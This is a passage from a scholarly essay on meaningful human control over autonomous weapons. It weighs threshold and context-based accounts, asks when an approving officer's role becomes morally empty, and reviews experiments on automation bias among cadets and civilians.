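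The argument from small steps does not work against such a rule. The army need not believe that the difference between 120 seconds and 119 matters in itself. An officer who stops at 119 has broken a rule that others rely on, which is a reason to object even if the missing second was harmless. A fixed minimum also lets people refuse further cuts when a busy headquarters trims a few seconds from its reviews every month, a real version of the sorites in which each cut looks trivial next to the one before.

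However, the time an operator spends reviewing a target is only a rough measure of control. Two minutes in front of a blank screen gives the operator no control, and judging a target in a crowded hospital district may take two hours. Road law requires drivers to drive carefully as well as obey the speed limit, and an army could likewise require operators to judge each target as well as spend at least two minutes on it.

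For law, convention is the best of these answers, but it has to be combined with the view that there is an indeterminate zone. Legislators may choose freely only within a range, and to choose well they have to know roughly where the clear cases begin.

### Range properties

Setting a minimum leaves open whether differences above it still matter. John Rawls faced a similar question about human equality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that people are owed justice because they can form a conception of a good life and have a sense of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees, but Rawls did not want the more capable to have stronger claims to justice. He therefore based equality on what he called a range property. Being inside a circle is an example, because all the points inside it are equally inside, although some are nearer the centre. Similarly, everyone whose capacities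 reach a certain minimum counts equally, however far above it they are.

In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), Ian Carter asks what justifies ignoring differences in people's capacities above the minimum. If the capacities matter so much, it seems odd that having more of them should not matter at all. Carter answers that once people have reached the minimum, respect for them requires others not to examine and grade their abilities. This is an independent moral reason to treat them as equals despite the variation.

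If the idea were applied to weapons, every commander above the minimum would be equally in control. Control would then be a threshold property even though all its components vary by degree. This is probably the most promising version of the threshold view, because someone who holds it can accept that variation and still deny that it matters above the minimum.

Carter's appeal to respect does not carry over to control, however. Someone who lives beside a target has no duty to avoid scrutinizing how well the commander understood the attack, and investigators ought to examine this after a mistaken strike. Ignoring differences in control would therefore need a justification other than respect, such as the need to assure soldiers that they will not be punished if they follow the rules. That need may justify treating soldiers alike in a criminal trial, but it does not justify ignoring the differences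 when designing a weapon or planning a raid.

More control than the minimum also often seems better. Suppose the minimum is two minutes of review and a commander has an hour to spare. Humanitarian law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, so a commander who stops at two minutes and hits a school has failed in that duty despite meeting the minimum.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly stopping the attack. Crootof objects that this requirement would make many existing weapons unlawful and could leave civilians worse off. For instance, a guided missile may kill fewer bystanders than a bomber with a human pilot, even if the pilot has more control. This objection shows that other considerations can outweigh extra control, but extra control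 could still have some value.

A fairer test compares two weapons that are both above the minimum, cost the same and are expected to kill the same number of civilians, but only one lets the commander review each strike. Many people would prefer that one, and would probably explain that the commander might catch a mistake, which means they do not really believe the expected deaths are the same. When the expected deaths are truly equal, the preference is much weaker. This suggests that above the minimum, control matters mostly because of the harm it prevents, and that a range property may describe whatever else is valuable about it.

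### A default level with agreed exceptions

A single minimum for all weapons would be too strict for some and too loose for others. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* therefore lets the minimum vary with the weapon and its use, but keeps the purposes of control fixed. It derives three roles that a human must always be able to play.

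The human must be a fail-safe actor who stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm to them. Machines make different mistakes from people. In tests with deliberately misleading inputs, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily notice. So even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, a human could still prevent some of its mistakes.

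The human must also be an "accountability attractor", meaning that if the weapon does something that would be a war crime, some person meets the conditions for criminal responsibility, which include intent or knowledge. In a chaotic battle, the commander and the weapon's programmers may all be able to say truthfully that they could not have foreseen what it would do. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the idea that the state could simply pay for all the damage regardless of fault, because compensation does not condemn anyone's crime.

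The remaining role, moral agency enactor, requires that decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property come from a moral agent and not from an artificial one. This applies to enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on Robert Sparrow's argument that it is disrespectful for a weapon to launch its own attack, because nobody has decided whether the target should live or die.

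A range property fits some of the roles better than others. It fits moral agency well, because it is unclear how a person who has really decided on an attack could decide on it more. The fail-safe role is a poor fit, because a human who catches nine mistakes in ten is a better fail-safe than one who catches six. Accountability is in between, since a court either convicts or acquits but can blame one defendant more than another.

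Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "bridge rules" to apply these roles to particular weapons. The rules take the form "if the weapon and its use are like this, then the human must have at least this much control". Relevant factors include whether the weapon defends or attacks, whether its targets are people or objects, whether civilians may be present, and whether it learns, loiters or operates in a swarm. The required control is one of five levels, adapted from Sharkey's. At level 1 the human selects the target, and at level 5 the human has no part in the attack after the weapon is activated.

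| Situation | Least control allowed |
|---|---|
| Any use that no international agreement exempts | Level 2: a program suggests targets and a human chooses |
| A target that human planners have already chosen | Level 3: a human approves the strike after checking that nothing relevant has changed |
| People, or objects with people inside, in a place without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | Level 3: a human approves the strike and can check for soldiers who are wounded or surrendering |
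| Defence against objects only, such as incoming rockets | Level 4: a human supervises and can abort |

The default is deliberately demanding: a state that wants less control than level 2 must name the weapon, justify the exception and get other states to agree. Amoroso and Tamburrini contrast this with the ICRC's proposal, which prohibits anti-personnel and unpredictable autonomous weapons and permits the rest under constraints. A new weapon that nobody has considered is therefore permitted with conditions under the ICRC's proposal but needs the higher levels of control under Amoroso and Tamburrini's. Their default is also a sensible way to handle the indeterminate zone, because it requires more control in doubtful cases until states agree otherwise.

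Amoroso and Tamburrini consider Level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the targeting decisions clearly belong to a human. For example, a commander who fires a group of missiles at a particular line of tanks has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. In one mode, the British Brimstone missile searches a designated area for targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this a borderline case and would not exempt it. They add that an earlier Brimstone with only this mode did not satisfy the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a human select the target by laser.

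The comparison counts against the area case, which passes under nearly every other account. In that case, the commander launches an offensive weapon that loiters for half an hour and picks its own radars. If a missile that cannot loiter fails even in a small box, this weapon should fail too. The commander could argue that the place is empty and that half an hour is short compared with the nine hours that the Israeli Harpy NG, one of Amoroso and Tamburrini's main worries, can loiter. The attack would be more likely to pass if the commander had already identified the particular radars and the weapon only had to find them.

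In the approval case, whether 20 seconds is enough depends on what the officer has to do in that time. If planners have already chosen and examined the target, the officer only has to confirm that nothing has changed, and 20 seconds with a clear live picture might be enough. If a machine has just proposed the target, level 3 is too low whether the officer has 20 seconds or ten minutes. Because the time an officer needs depends on the task, there may be no single number of seconds that the one-second argument could be used against. The operator in the no-authority case appears to be at level 4 but has no real power to override, so the weapon is effectively at level 5 and fails.

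The exceptions have weaknesses. A small revision can change their scope a lot. Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 version of the level 4 exception covered any exclusively defensive weapon, but they later narrowed it to defence against objects only. The exceptions also depend on consensus. If one state can block an exception for a useful missile shield because its rival owns the shield, the rival may stay out of the treaty.

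### Setting the type and degree of control by context

Boulanin and colleagues vary the requirements more finely. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, experts worked through fictional uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They changed the surroundings, targets, sensors and other features to see which controls each situation needed. They concluded that no single combination of controls was likely to suit every situation, because the right one depends on the weapon, the environment and the users.

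Whether a weapon needs live human supervision depends partly on the type of target. A weapon aimed at people probably always needs live human supervision or direct control, because a soldier can surrender at any moment. A weapon aimed only at objects might need no live supervision in narrow circumstances, if other limits make it certain enough that no protected person is at risk.

The number of supervisors can vary too. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely:

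number of people = number of vehicles + number of payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. A single drone that carries a camera and a missile would need 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 people, and two such drones would need 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. This is a simple example of a minimum that depends on the situation.

Two requirements stay the same throughout. The user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon where it will operate. The user must also exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in each attack, which requires effective influence over how the weapon functions. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack starts when somebody activates the weapon, because anyone who fits its target description is in danger from then on. On this reading, the area case is one attack that begins at launch, and the commander can judge it as a whole.

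The area case may therefore well pass Boulanin and colleagues' test, since the limits on target, place and time make the effects fairly certain. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably reject the same attack, even though both accounts let the minimum depend on context. They disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of doubt. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether the commander can be reasonably certain of the effects, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini also ask whether states have agreed to an exception.

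### A minimum that may exclude nothing

If the minimum always adjusts to the situation, a government may be able to justify any level of control by how it describes the situation. It can cite the speed of modern war when a weapon is too fast to supervise, or say that supervision is impossible when the enemy jams the radio link. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) makes a related complaint, blaming much of the failure of more than a dozen years of diplomatic talks on states' insistence on using meaningful human control to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

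The worry is partly about which facts can justify lowering the minimum. Less control may be needed in an empty desert because the risk to civilians is lower there. A jammed radio makes control harder to maintain without reducing that risk, so treating it as a reason to accept less control confuses how hard a safeguard is to maintain with how much it is needed. Boulanin and colleagues avoid this mistake by saying that if an enemy might cut the communications link, the army has to place stricter limits on the targets or add a fail-safe.

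Even so, a skilful lawyer could find some fact about risk to justify almost anything. The obvious remedy is a fixed lower limit that no context can reduce. In symbols, let g be the control that the context calls for and f the fixed limit:

required minimum = whichever is larger, f or g

In a city, the level of control that the circumstances require (g) may be far above the fixed minimum (f), so f makes no difference. In an empty desert, g may fall almost to zero, and the required level is then f.

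The pass mark that Nayak and colleagues propose for cyber weapons happens to include such a lower limit. The pass mark is 0.28 even when the target is certainly not civilian, which is high enough to exclude the worst of the operations they scored. The best operation fails only when the target is more than about 54 per cent likely to be civilian. But the lower limit is not really fixed, because it depends on their minimum ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. A government that lowered this ratio from 15 down to 1 would reduce the limit to zero.

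A limit expressed in words may be harder to negotiate away. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) proposes a "bare minimum" of human agency, which requires a human's judgement to be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of what happened. Davidovic means this in an everyday sense. If someone asked why the weapon hit this target and not another, the human's judgement would be among the first things people mentioned.

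Armies want agents based on large language models that could combine drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture of the battlefield. Davidovic concludes that some of these agents cannot meet this minimum in lethal operations, even with human monitoring, because only another AI system could follow everything they do in real time. For example, a commander might tell an agent that a hostage is on one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent would then decide which sensors to consult, how to treat conflicting reports and when to ask a human for help. If it identified the wrong truck and soldiers fired on the one with the hostage, the commander's instruction would not explain why the soldiers chose that truck.

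This at least answers the objection that the minimum excludes nothing. "Key part" is vague, but a fixed limit can be imprecise and still exclude the cases that clearly fall below it. It is still unclear whether the limit should apply when almost nothing is at stake, as when a weapon hunts unmanned decoys in mid-ocean. A limit based only on preventing harm would be hard to defend there. One based on accountability is easier to defend, because someone should still have to answer for it if the weapon hits a fishing boat nobody expected.

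Crootof's "floor" consists of the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and Crootof would reject any definition of control that increased the risk to soldiers and civilians. The floor stops a requirement of control from weakening the protection people already have, and it may limit how much control the law can demand. It does not guarantee any particular amount of human control, so it cannot replace a fixed minimum.

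### Command in place of control

Others think control is the wrong thing to set a minimum for. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that commanders treat autonomous machines in a similar way to how many Western armies treat human subordinates under "mission command". The commander states the purpose, the limits and the intended result, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, and argue that it slows the machine down and gives the enemy a radio link to attack.

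They illustrate the idea with a casualty evacuation. A wounded soldier needs surgery and aircraft cannot reach the area, so a commander sends the soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. The commander chooses one of three routes and sets the vehicle to request approval before any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to send a request, gets no connection and goes ahead, and the commander approves the detour when the request arrives.

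Going ahead was sensible because the aim was to save a life and waiting could have been fatal. The same flexibility would be alarming in an attack. Suppose the commander had restricted a weapon to a box on the map, and it lost contact and pursued a target beyond the edge, with approval left until later. The limit would have failed when it was needed. Command could replace control in attacks only if some limits stayed fixed when communications failed, and the purpose of a required minimum is to set those limits.

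Mission command also relies on the subordinate being a second person who can recognise an unlawful order, refuse it and stand trial for obeying it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust between commander and machine is impossible, but think the commander's confidence in the machine can be enough. However, even a very dependable machine does not add this second person, so a commander should need tighter limits on a machine than on a human lieutenant.

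An earlier chapter with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), focuses on time, because some weapons act too fast for anyone to follow and others too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. Devitt suggests that commanders work through a weapon's decisions with experts in advance, perhaps using a simulation that slows down a fast weapon or speeds up a slow one. They would then write an "advance control directive" that sets out what the weapon may do. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide.

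The one-second argument should therefore include the time spent on the directive. A commander might spend ten hours on a directive for a weapon that acts in a tenth of a second, and the time just before the strike would then be a poor measure of how much thought went into it. But the medical comparison is weaker than it looks. A patient's directive has authority largely because it concerns the patient's own body. The people near a target have not agreed to anything, and the commander may know nothing about them.

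Command is itself a matter of degree. "Destroy these four radars before noon" leaves a machine much less to decide than "clear the valley", and "win the campaign" leaves it nearly everything. A government that replaced control with command would still have to decide how broad an order can be before the human giving it leaves too much to the machine.

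## When human involvement becomes morally empty

Anyone who says an order leaves too much to the machine, or that an officer knows too little, needs some idea of what human control is supposed to achieve. Without one, it is hard to tell weak control from a role that contributes nothing.

### What control is for

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the expert group, points out that existing weapons treaties are meant to secure distinction, proportionality and precautions, not to increase human control as such. Control can help with that, but it "is not, and should not be, an end in itself".

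People who ask for human control usually want it to prevent wrongful harm, to ensure that someone can fairly answer for an attack, and to show those attacked a minimum of respect by having another person decide to attack them. These purposes underlie the three roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini assign to humans. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) apply the same roles to software that only recommends targets, and consider preventing failures the most important role for such software. They say that a person who signs off on each strike without a real chance to check it provides a "procedural façade of control".

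Human involvement is morally empty when it does nothing to prevent harm, keep people answerable or show the targets respect. One way to test for this is to imagine replacing the officer who approves strikes with a timer that approves every strike after 20 seconds. If the timer would do as well on all three counts, the officer's role was empty. An officer who catches only one in fifty mistaken strikes is a poor safeguard, but the role is not empty, because the timer would catch none.

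### Three ways for a role to be empty

All three purposes depend on a choice that makes a difference, that the person understands, and that the person can base on reasons. A role that completely lacks any one of these features is morally empty.

Human involvement can be morally empty because the human's choice changes nothing. If a missile will hit the same building whatever the watching officer does, the officer cannot prevent the harm, cannot fairly be held responsible for it and has decided nothing about the people inside. The same is true if the abort command always arrives after impact, or if headquarters automatically reverses every refusal.

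The human may also know nothing relevant to the choice. An officer might know the weapon's range, its remaining fuel and the weather, but not whether the target is a barracks or a block of flats. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that being able to change a machine's course does not help people who lack the information to decide when to do so.

Refusing strikes blindly does not solve this problem. Suppose a program recommends 100 strikes, 20 of them wrongful, and an officer who knows nothing about the targets refuses 10 at random. On average, the officer stops 2 wrongful strikes and 8 lawful ones, so 18 of the 90 that go ahead are wrongful, which is still 20 per cent. The officer has reduced the harm only by reducing the number of attacks, which a random number generator could also have done.

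Finally, the human may not be free to act on reasons. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz draws on Fischer and Ravizza to argue that moral agents need adequate knowledge and a way of deciding that is their own, free from duress and undue influence. An operator who sees an excellent reason to stop an attack, but would act the same way without that reason, contributes no more than one who sees nothing.

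### The watching commander

In the no-recall case, the commander's choice changes nothing, so the role seems empty. The best argument against this verdict is that witnesses matter. A nurse who sits with a dying patient cannot save them, but few people would call the nurse's presence worthless. The commander may be the only person who pays attention to the fact that people are dying, and their testimony may later help convict whoever launched the attack. Witnessing therefore appears to serve both respect and answerability.

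However, the commander's presence serves these purposes without any choice about the attack. A camera could supply most of the evidence, and the commander's attention comes after somebody else has decided that these people should die. The commander's presence has some value, but not the kind that people want from control. The definition of emptiness therefore needs a small correction. Human involvement is empty when the person's choices about the attack don't serve these purposes, even if their presence does, so the commander's role is empty.

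### The approving officer

In the approval case, human involvement is nearly empty because the officer knows too little. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, explains how targeting software can cause this. Civilians who join the fighting lose their legal protection only while they take part, so an officer has to know what a person is doing now. A program that builds target profiles selects features for their usefulness, and these features, such as patterns in phone signals, may have little to do with that legal question. The officer then receives a finished recommendation without the context needed to interpret the data. Villar calls approval under these conditions a mere "nominal input".

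That conclusion is too strong for some systems. As Villar accepts, software that only displays information leaves room for judgement, and a program that produces recommendations could also let the officer open the images and messages they are based on.

A defender of the officer can also say that 20 seconds is often enough to notice a gross mistake. If the screen includes a photograph and the supposed rocket launcher is plainly a school bus, the officer needs only a glance. Even checking only that the target is male, as one Israeli source described to journalists, would stop a few strikes that a timer would let through. The officer's role is therefore empty only if the screen shows nothing beyond the recommendation. In the test case the officer sees a little more, so the role is nearly but not completely empty.

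### The operator who may not refuse

The operator in the no-authority case understands the attack and could stop it, but has orders not to. The strongest objection to calling this operator's involvement morally empty is that an order does not remove a person's freedom. International criminal law does not excuse soldiers who obey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. If the operator sees the weapon turn towards a crowded playground, then under the law they should stop the attack whatever their orders say, and some operators would.

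This reply is right about the worst attacks. It is weaker for attacks that are questionable but not obviously criminal, such as one that might kill six civilians to destroy a fuel depot of uncertain value. The operator's judgement would be most useful in these cases, but the order prevents them from acting on it. The role is therefore empty for most decisions an operator might face. It keeps some value as a last resort, but the army can hardly claim credit for that, since the safeguard works only if the operator disobeys.

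Amoroso and colleagues describe incentives that can take away an officer's freedom to refuse, much as an explicit prohibition would. An officer who overrides the software may be blamed personally if the decision turns out badly, but can blame the software after accepting a bad recommendation. If superiors also reward a high rate of approvals, an officer with full formal authority may have little more freedom to refuse than one with no authority.

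### The reflexive button

In a working paper for the Geneva talks in August 2018, the United States described a hypothetical operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon, but who only presses a button reflexively to approve the strikes it recommends. This operator would exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

Article 36 had used almost the same example but concluded that such an operator lacks control. The United States infers that an operator can have control without exercising judgement, and that negotiators should therefore discuss judgement. It held the same position in March 2026, when its delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

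Much of this disagreement is about words. If control must be morally adequate to count as "meaningful", an operator who exercises no judgement does not have it. But the United States also makes the substantive point that automation can improve judgement. A crew that no longer has to steer a missile by hand has more time to study what is around the target.

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, read the remark as a contrast between judgement exercised when a weapon is designed and direct control by an operator. That fits American policy, which relies heavily on testing and design, although they add that the policy also requires a weapon to stop or ask for further human input if it cannot complete an attack as intended. But even if the designers did their work very well, the person at the button would still add little or nothing to it.

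### Moral crumple zones

An operator who contributes little to an attack may still take most of the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for people who are held responsible when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. TheQphrase compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

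One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. Nothing in the control room directly showed the water level, and the reading the operators relied on wrongly suggested there was plenty, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Part of the core melted. Within two weeks a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The public learned only later that managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters.

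A more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. But public attention soon moved to the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

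This differs from ordinary scapegoating because the system's design helps determine who takes the blame. Elish's example is the aircraft autopilot, which has worked correctly under American certification rules if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, only the pilot can have malfunctioned under those rules. On Elish's account, this happened when an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to a startled crew.

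Operators are not always blamed when automation fails. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish also writes about public perceptions, mostly American ones, and does not show that courts would judge the same way.

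The operators in these examples had some influence. Those at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, which is partly why the blame stuck to them. This suggests that the approving officer is more likely to become a crumple zone than the commander in the no-recall case, who pressed nothing. The operator in the no-authority case is also at risk, because an investigator will find a working abort button and may not ask about the orders.

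The United States insists that people remain responsible for their decisions to use force, whatever weapon they use, because machines are not moral agents and cannot take over that responsibility. This rule is fair to a commander who understood a weapon and chose to launch it, but it could turn an officer who never had the means to judge a strike into a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for an outcome they had little control over.

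### Why an empty role can be worse than none

By definition, an empty role serves none of the purposes of human control, so in itself it is neither better nor worse than having nobody there. It becomes worse when other people rely on it. Designers may tolerate more errors because they expect an officer to check the results, and commanders may send the weapon where they would never send one that fired without approval.

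Suppose an army would let a program strike without human approval only if at most 2 per cent of its strikes were wrongful, but would accept 10 per cent if an officer had to approve each strike. If the officer catches nothing, 1,000 strikes will include 100 wrongful ones instead of 20. The officer would have to catch 80 of those 100 to make up for the lower standard. These figures are invented, and the harm depends on the army relaxing its standards, but it would obviously be tempted to.

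The public may relax its standards as well. Villar argues that people regard a military operation as legitimate partly because they believe soldiers take care to spare civilians. Having a human approve each target suggests that somebody is taking this care. If the human cannot assess them, the legitimacy is "illusory", and voters may accept attacks they would have opposed had they known that a machine was in effect choosing the targets.

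An empty human role can also make it harder to hold the right people responsible. If nobody approved the strikes, an inquiry into a bombed clinic would have to start with the commander who ordered the system into use and the company that built it. But when an officer has formally approved them, the inquiry can stop with that officer. The officer is then blamed unfairly, and the people who could prevent the next mistake have less reason to change anything.

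The argument shows that armies should not count an empty role as a safeguard, but not that they should simply remove such officers. Armies could give an officer already at the screen better information, more time or a real right to refuse, and improving an existing post may be easier than creating one after an army has learned to work without it.

### Schwarz's doubt

Schwarz is "doubtful" that people can keep the control that a morally meaningful decision requires when AI takes a large part in targeting, even if a human makes the final decision. On this view, better screens and more time may not be enough to give the officer's role any moral meaning.

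Schwarz argues that people who work within a complex digital system are not independent of it, because it shapes what they notice and which options they consider. Most discussions of control instead treat a weapon as a tool that does what its user wants. Training might correct the habit of automatic reasoning that Sharkey describes, but frequent software updates make it hard for operators to reliably understand how the system behaves.

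Operators also cannot assess the machine as they would a colleague. If a human commander orders attacks that fall mostly on people with darker skin, the operator may know enough about the commander's background and prejudices to challenge the order. With an opaque classifier that has the same bias, the operator has much less information for challenging its recommendations. Speed makes these problems worse, partly because a recommendation that arrives in seconds seems to require an equally quick response.

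The point about opaque classifiers is the strongest, since more time does not help an officer who has nothing relevant to examine. But the argument as a whole does not go as far as showing that human involvement becomes morally empty. Schwarz writes that AI systems "progressively close" the space for moral agency, which is a claim about degree. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), which traces the use of numbers in targeting from the Vietnam War to AI, warns more cautiously that relying too much on computational models risks displacing the judgement that proportionality requires. This leaves open that armies could rely on them less. Schwarz also accepts that meaningful human control is a useful legal concept, because it can protect a minimum of human involvement.

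### Control before launch

The main reply to this doubt is that people can exercise control earlier, by limiting what the weapon has to do. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar to sense shape and also detects engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A careful commander therefore keeps it away from farms and building sites, or uses it at night when the farmers are at home, and can also program it not to attack anything with certain markings. The commander cannot choose each target, but these limits rule out most of the wrong ones.

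The United States gives similar examples, such as confining a weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters or having it respond only to radar frequencies that civilian objects do not normally emit. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025) extends the idea to a system's whole life, from before development to the review after use.

Wood calls weapons of this kind "will-extending", because they carry out what a person has decided. Software that recommends targets is often "will-offloading", because people leave the decision to it. On this view, people who defer to its recommendations control nothing, even if they give final approval to every strike. The commander in the area case therefore has more control than the officer in the approval case, although only the officer approves individual strikes.

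This is a good answer to Schwarz when the commander's limits remove the need to tell fighters from civilians. In an empty desert, the commander doesn't need to understand how a classifier separates the two, because there are no civilians. In a city, a weapon that picks out people by their behaviour would still have to make that distinction within the area the commander set, so Schwarz's doubt returns. Wood also assumes that commanders act in good faith and know their weapons well, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

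Earlier control by a commander does not make the officer's approval meaningful either. If the commander has limited the targets, place and time so well that hardly any strike could be wrongful, the attack may be under meaningful human control, but the officer's approval adds almost nothing to that control.

### Whether zero is a natural threshold

Someone who thinks that control is entirely a matter of degree may still have to accept one threshold, the point where control reaches zero. The argument is short:

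- Involvement is empty when what makes it valuable is absent.
- Absence is not a matter of degree.
- Therefore there is a natural boundary between empty involvement and the rest.

The premise about absence is plausible. One glass can hold less water than another, but a glass with a single drop in it is not strictly empty. The officer's knowledge also has an exact zero point. Let *w* be the chance that the officer refuses a wrongful strike and *r* the chance that they refuse a rightful one. If *w* = *r*, the officer's refusals have nothing to do with whether a strike is wrongful, as with the officer who refused one strike in ten at random. If *w* is greater than *r*, the officer adds something. This boundary is natural because no legislator has to choose it, unlike a two-minute minimum for review.

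Human causal influence over a weapon can reach zero, as when a commander watches a missile that has no recall link and cannot change where it lands. The usual objection, that real cases approach zero without reaching it, is more plausible for agency and judgement. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) places the sharing of agency between people and machines on a spectrum, and most approving officers are probably above the bottom of it. The American phrase "little, if any" judgement covers both a small amount of judgement and none.

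The objection is stronger for knowledge and freedom. Suppose an officer refuses 2 per cent of wrongful strikes and 1 per cent of rightful ones. In 1,000 wrongful strikes, the officer stops 20, which is 10 more than someone refusing 1 per cent at random would stop. That effect is more than zero, but no sensible army would rely on it. It would also be very hard to detect, because by the usual statistical standards a researcher would need to see the officer's decisions on about 2,300 strikes of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of finding the difference.

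Human involvement can be worse than having no effect. A prejudiced officer might refuse 5 per cent of rightful strikes and only 1 per cent of wrongful ones, because most of the wrongful ones hit a group that the officer despises. The strikes that go ahead would then be slightly more likely to be wrongful. A law that excluded only empty roles would still allow this one, because the officer has real influence.

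A human role can also be empty in more than one sense, because it can serve one purpose of control and fail another. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the weapon, though in a grossly negligent way. That person is fully answerable for whoever the bullet hits, but has neither tried to prevent harm nor made any decision about the victim. A passing technician who sees a school on the screen and hits the emergency stop prevents harm, but is not answerable for the attacks that nobody stopped. Neither role is empty if "empty" means failing every purpose, but both are if failing one is enough. The argument from absence cannot settle which meaning a law should use.

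A pure degree view therefore contains a boundary at zero, and some real cases fall on the wrong side of it. But crossing that boundary may make little moral difference. Preventing 10 wrongful strikes in 1,000 is only slightly better than preventing none, and an officer who knows almost nothing about the people on the screen has hardly made a decision about them. An army could comply with a ban on empty involvement by adding very little information to the officer's screen, such as one blurred photograph.

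## Evidence on how much difference human approval makes

An officer's approval can prevent harm only if the officer would sometimes refuse a wrongful strike. Experiments can estimate how often people refuse bad advice. Most of these experiments study automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Participants typically make a judgement, see a recommendation that the researchers have sometimes made wrong on purpose, and then give a final answer.

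### Experiments on military decisions

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8 per cent of rounds, compared with 18 per cent for 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Both figures are adjusted for differences such as sex and knowledge of AI.

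The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had had extensive testing and training (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). This information made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results but accept that they cannot prove it.

These results probably make both groups look harder to mislead than they were. The counts appear to include rounds where a person's first answer was already wrong and matched the machine's, so there was no correct answer to abandon. The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the officer in the approval case starts from the machine's proposal, which is the situation that worries Sharkey.

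Civilians deferred to a machine far more often in a simulated drone war. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second.

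Holbrook and colleagues stress that this task does not resemble real military procedures. Their rates are also not directly comparable with those for the cadets, because the rates cover only rounds in which the machine disagreed. But a plausible explanation for the contrast is that the cadets could check the advice against a picture, while the drone pilots had only a faint memory, in which they were only about 55 per cent confident. People seem to resist bad advice when they have independent information, which the officer in the approval case mostly lacks.

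Advice can change moral judgements too. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant, either a robot (41 cadets) or a human (21). They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have been second thoughts. Still, the cadets deferred to a human about as often as to a robot, which suggests that replacing software with a human analyst would not by itself make an approving officer more independent.

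### Earlier surveys and laboratory work

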